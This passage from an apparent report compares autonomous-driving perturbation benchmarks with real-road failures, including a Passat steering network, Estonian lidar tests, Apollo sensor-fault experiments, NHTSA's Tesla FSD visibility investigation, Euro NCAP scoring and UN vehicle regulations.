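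The results with real raindrops complicate the earlier comparison with glass blur. The original network passed with artificial raindrops at full strength but failed all three drives with real ones. The offline test had ranked raindrops among the more harmful perturbations, so here it predicted the effect of real raindrops better than the road test with artificial ones did. Artificial sun glare was closer to the real thing. The original network failed at three levels of artificial glare and in all three drives with real glare.

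Every result comes from one car on the street where DAVE-2 had trained. The team drove in different seasons, and the parked cars changed from day to day, so the network couldn't repeat a memorised path. It could still have learned the position of each bend from familiar houses and trees. The changes in parked cars also make cross-track errors hard to compare across days. The original network's error of 1.18 metres without perturbation is larger than most of the errors from the perturbed drives, probably because the best path around the parked cars had changed.

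### A Lexus with two accidental perturbations

An older experiment gives some idea of how much familiarity with a route matters. In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) trained steering networks on about 460 kilometres of Estonian rally roads, some using camera images and others using lidar data arranged as an image. They tested the networks in a Lexus RX 450h on a 4.3-kilometre section, in both directions, at 80% of a human driver's speed.

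Three lidar networks that had never trained on the test section needed two or three interventions each, while one that had trained on it needed none. Among the camera networks, the one that had trained on the section needed three interventions and the others needed two, four and seven, so familiarity made no clear difference. But the networks familiar with the section had trained on only one recording of it in each direction. The Passat's network had trained on 150 drives along its street and may have depended much more on familiarity.

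Two mistakes turned the Estonian tests into a perturbation experiment. The software once swapped the red and blue channels of the camera image, and the lidar was once out of the position it had during training. After the lidar moved, one lidar network's average offline error rose only from 5.9 to 7.5 degrees of steering-wheel angle, but the distance between interventions fell about tenfold, from 4.2 kilometres to 436 metres. The drives took place in different seasons, so the move may not be the only cause.

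Across 17 tests, offline error and distance per intervention had a correlation of −0.76, which is negative because longer distances are better. This looks stronger than the 0.56 for the Passat, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Tampuu and colleagues compared different networks and used Pearson's correlation, which works with values instead of ranks. Their result also depends heavily on the eight tests with faulty input, which all had larger offline errors and shorter distances between interventions than any of the nine normal tests. Offline testing would have revealed both mistakes, but this doesn't show that it can rank subtler problems.

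The smoothness of the steering commands on recorded data predicted interventions about as well as the size of the errors did, with a correlation of −0.72. Measuring smoothness requires a recording but not the correct steering commands. It isn't enough on its own, because a network that always steers straight ahead would get a perfect score.

### Do failures in simulation recur on a real vehicle?

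In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Baidu's Apollo in a simulator instead of on recorded data. Apollo is a modular driving system that combines camera and lidar data. For each kind of sensor fault, a genetic algorithm searched across 100 scenarios for settings that caused a safety violation. The team counted a violation only if Apollo handled the same scenario safely without the fault.

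Tilting the camera caused an average of 0.6 violations, while tilting the lidar caused 95. Both sensors fed the same driving system, so this compares them better than the Passat study does. Apollo could apparently use its lidar to compensate for a misaligned camera, but not the reverse. Camera faults that hid or distorted much of the image did more harm than tilting it. The worst of these, a broken lens, caused 34 violations.

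The team then recreated some of these violations with a real vehicle, built on a Pix Hooke chassis instead of a production car. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on the lens, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a strong torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of cars and pedestrians. For each fault, they selected ten violations from the simulator and repeated the selection five times.

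| Fault | Simulated violations that recurred |
|---|---|
| Partly covered camera lens | 60% |
| Confetti on the camera lens | 62% |
| Moved lidar | 80% |
| Tilted lidar | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% |

These rates are encouraging for simulation, but they cover only failures already seen in the simulator. Tian and colleagues chose faults that had caused many violations there and recreated only scenarios in which Apollo had failed. They didn't try faults that had looked harmless, such as a tilted camera, so the experiment can't show how many real failures the simulator would have missed. Offline testing missed such a failure with glass blur on the Passat.

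None of these experiments on real vehicles altered radar data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents software that can simulate faults in cameras, lidars and radars, including combinations such as a broken lens with condensation, but demonstrates it on recorded data.

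## What crash records and official track tests add

Low sun stopped the Passat's original network on all three of its drives, but that was a research network tested on one street. Crash records can show whether cars that people own fail in the same conditions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that detects the road only with cameras, is a well-documented case.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

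In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes with Tesla's FSD engaged in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine, with one person dead and one injured, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency then moved the case to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

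The alleged defect is specifically in FSD's degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

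Tesla introduced the detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also notes that Tesla has publicly said a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

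NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, asked Tesla for the evidence behind such statements. Tesla had to state how far away its system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how many of its training examples show fog, glare or dust. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The reply was due on 12 August. The investigation was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), and no recall had been reported by early December.

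The nine crashes show that a system on sale can fail in glare, fog and dust, but not that these conditions cause more crashes than others, because NHTSA was looking specifically for crashes in poor visibility. The count may be too low, since Tesla told the agency that gaps in the company's data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

### Why crash counts are not failure rates

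Many of NHTSA's cases start with a crash report that the manufacturer must file. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named companies to report a Level 2 crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Level 3 and above, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, and many that caused only property damage.

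The most common failure in the road competitions, a car drifting out of its lane without hitting anything, appears in neither set of crash reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects a proposal to collect data on near misses because it would create extra work for companies.

The reports are also uneven because some manufacturers receive data from a car almost immediately after a crash, while others learn of it only if the owner complains. A company with better data can therefore appear to have more crashes. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. A researcher would need all three to match a crash to a benchmark test.

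The most serious gap is distance. To compare conditions, one needs the rate

$$r_c = \frac{N_c}{D_c},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of crashes in condition $c$ and $D_c$ is the distance driven in that condition with the system on. Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes in fog and 90 in clear air. If it drove 1 million miles in fog and 99 million in clear air, the rates are 10 and 0.9 crashes per million miles, so fog is eleven times as dangerous despite accounting for only a tenth of the crashes. If the fleet drove 10 million miles in fog and 90 million in clear air, fog makes no difference at all. The crash counts are identical in both cases.

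Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year, but it calls the order an early-warning mechanism and declined in May 2026 to add a mileage requirement. The agency can request mileage in a particular investigation, and it has asked Tesla for monthly totals by driving mode. It did not ask for a breakdown by weather, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate for fog or glare.

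The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had asked for standard monthly mileage reports. Its letter, IIHS (2026), shows how much filtering the crash data need before anyone calculates a rate. In a study of Level 4 vehicles, the institute excluded 25% of the records because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes because they were less severe than those human drivers normally report to the police, which left about one in six of the original records.

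According to Tesla figures reported in Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), cars using FSD travel 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between collisions that deploy an airbag, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. These figures describe FSD and its supervising driver together. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and if they switch it off in fog, the hardest miles count as manual driving. FSD could therefore have a good average and still perform poorly in glare or fog.

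### How Euro NCAP grades assisted driving

Official tests avoid the problem of unknown distance because every car faces the same conditions. Euro NCAP, a voluntary European rating programme, grades systems that combine adaptive cruise control with lane centering. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) sets the total score as

$$S = \min(V, E) + B,$$

where $V$ is the score for the assistance the car provides, $E$ the score for keeping the driver engaged, and $B$ the score for safety backup, which covers system failure, drivers who fall asleep or become unresponsive, and collision avoidance. The maximum is 200 points. A car needs 160 for "very good", 140 for "good", 120 for "moderate" and 100 for "entry".

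Taking the lower of $V$ and $E$ prevents a high assistance score from making up for a low engagement score. A car with 90 points for assistance, 60 for engagement and 75 for backup gets 60 + 75 = 135, which is graded "moderate". Raising its assistance score to 100 would not change the total, but raising its engagement score to 90 would bring the total to 165, which is graded "very good".

The engagement score has four equal parts: the information given to buyers, the display of the system's status, driver monitoring, and how well the system cooperates when the driver steers. A system earns 10 points for its name if the name contains a word such as "assist". Names that suggest more automation than the car offers, such as those containing "auto", "pilot" or "self-drive", break the rule, so "Full Self-Driving" would presumably earn none of those 10 points.

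The engagement score accounts for poor visibility through the status display. If bad conditions or a blocked or failed sensor reduce the assistance, the car earns 1.25 points for changing its main indicator and 2.5 for adding a sound or a vibration. This is close to the subject of NHTSA's investigation, but the points reward telling the driver about a reduction that has already happened. If a system never detects the fog, and so never reduces its assistance, the tester would have no such change to observe.

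In the driving tests of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), the car follows a fully marked lane with cruise control set to its shortest following distance. It encounters a pedestrian or cyclist, as well as dummy cars and motorcycles ahead, some of which cut in or move aside. Only braking of up to 5 m/s², with a small tolerance, counts as cruise control, so a car can't earn points for cruise control with a last-moment emergency stop.

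That limit shows why NHTSA asked Tesla about detection distance. Ignoring any delay, the highest speed from which a car can stop within a distance $d$ at a deceleration $a$ is

$$v = \sqrt{2ad}.$$

A car braking at 5 m/s² can stop from 130 km/h if it first detects a stationary vehicle at 130 metres. If fog cuts the detection distance to 50 metres, the car can stop only from about 80 km/h, and at 20 metres only from 51 km/h. A car that passes a test in clear air may therefore be unable to stop in time in fog unless it slows down first.

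The protocol's scoring table gives 15 points for cruise control and 5 for steering, with no item for driving in rain, fog or glare. Under speed assistance, a car earns 0.4 points for displaying the correct limit when a lower one applies on wet roads. Euro NCAP also checks the speed-limit display over at least 2,000 km of public road in three to five countries, with at least a tenth of the distance at night. Neither check tests whether the car can detect a vehicle through spray.

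### The UN rules

Euro NCAP's grades are voluntary, but in countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations, a system must meet the relevant rules before it goes on sale. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. The original 2020 text limited it to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The track tests in Regulation 157 include staying in the lane for at least five minutes, stopping for a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian, following another vehicle, and reacting when a vehicle cuts in or when the one ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle. For a slower vehicle that cuts in after moving sideways in plain view, the original text requires the car to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

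$$\text{TTC} = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. The first term is the time a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay. If the other vehicle is 36 km/h slower, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of just under 12 metres. This is a more precise pass criterion than the leaderboards use, since they penalise a collision without asking whether the car could have avoided it.

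The tests take place in conditions in which the system can switch on, so a system designed not to work in fog doesn't have to be tested in fog. The regulation instead requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to respond, for instance by slowing down or handing control back to the driver.

Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which are Level 2. The system has to monitor whether the driver is paying attention and escalate its warnings if not. Authorities examine the manufacturer's safety documentation and run tests on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer has to declare the system's limits, so it is important that a car can detect when it has reached one, which NHTSA suspects Teslas often can't do.

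### Where benchmarks and road failures overlap

| Condition | Benchmarks and perturbation studies | NHTSA's Tesla investigation | Euro NCAP's driving points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | Artificial and real glare on the Passat | Named as a cause of poor visibility | None |
| Fog | Simulators and image filters | Named as a cause of poor visibility | None |
| Dust or smoke | A generated dust storm; smoke overlays | Dust named as a cause; Tesla asked about smoke | None |
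| Rain | Simulators, filters and real raindrops | Left out if the wipers can clear it | Only for displaying speed limits |
| Other road users | On leaderboards, but not in the road competitions | Vehicles ahead lost or never detected | Cars, motorcycles, pedestrians, cyclists |
| A supervising driver | Absent | Late or missing warnings | Scored separately, as engagement |

Glare and fog clearly match the conditions in NHTSA's investigation of FSD, and dust matches more loosely. Rain is one of the most common perturbations, but it isn't an established match, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle can't clear and notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness. The investigation therefore can't show whether rain is a problem for FSD. Many other perturbations, such as zigzags and false colour, don't correspond to anything in NHTSA's documents.

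Even when a benchmark has the same kind of weather as a real crash, the system often fails in a different way. DAVE-2 left its lane in artificial fog on an empty road, whereas the Teslas in the crashes that NHTSA found in the company's responses failed to keep track of a vehicle ahead. A lane-keeping test without traffic can't produce that failure. Tests of object detectors on corrupted street scenes come closer to it, as does the reconstructed rain in which UniAD hit a car that cut in.

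Benchmarks test the software without a driver, and an attentive driver would prevent many of the failures they count. These failures should therefore be far more frequent than crashes, even for the same software. The driver's state also matters on the road. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, though they had not confirmed that it was on.

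The benchmarks also don't score warnings. A system that alerts the driver five seconds before it loses the lane in fog gets the same score as one that gives no alert, although the first is much safer to supervise. Because the tester knows exactly when the fog begins, perturbation studies could easily measure the difference by recording when the system first reports a problem and how long the driver then has to react. Official tests do score the warning, but they give no driving points for coping with the fog.

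A search found no studies linking a competition or leaderboard score to crashes or interventions in deployed vehicles. The nearest evidence comes from the Lexus and the Passat, where errors on recorded data partly predicted failures on the road, but these were research systems on short routes. A direct comparison would require running the same software version on the benchmark and in customers' cars, and knowing how far those cars drove in each kind of weather. Leaderboards mostly rank research systems that are not for sale, and NHTSA's crash reports do not include the distances driven.
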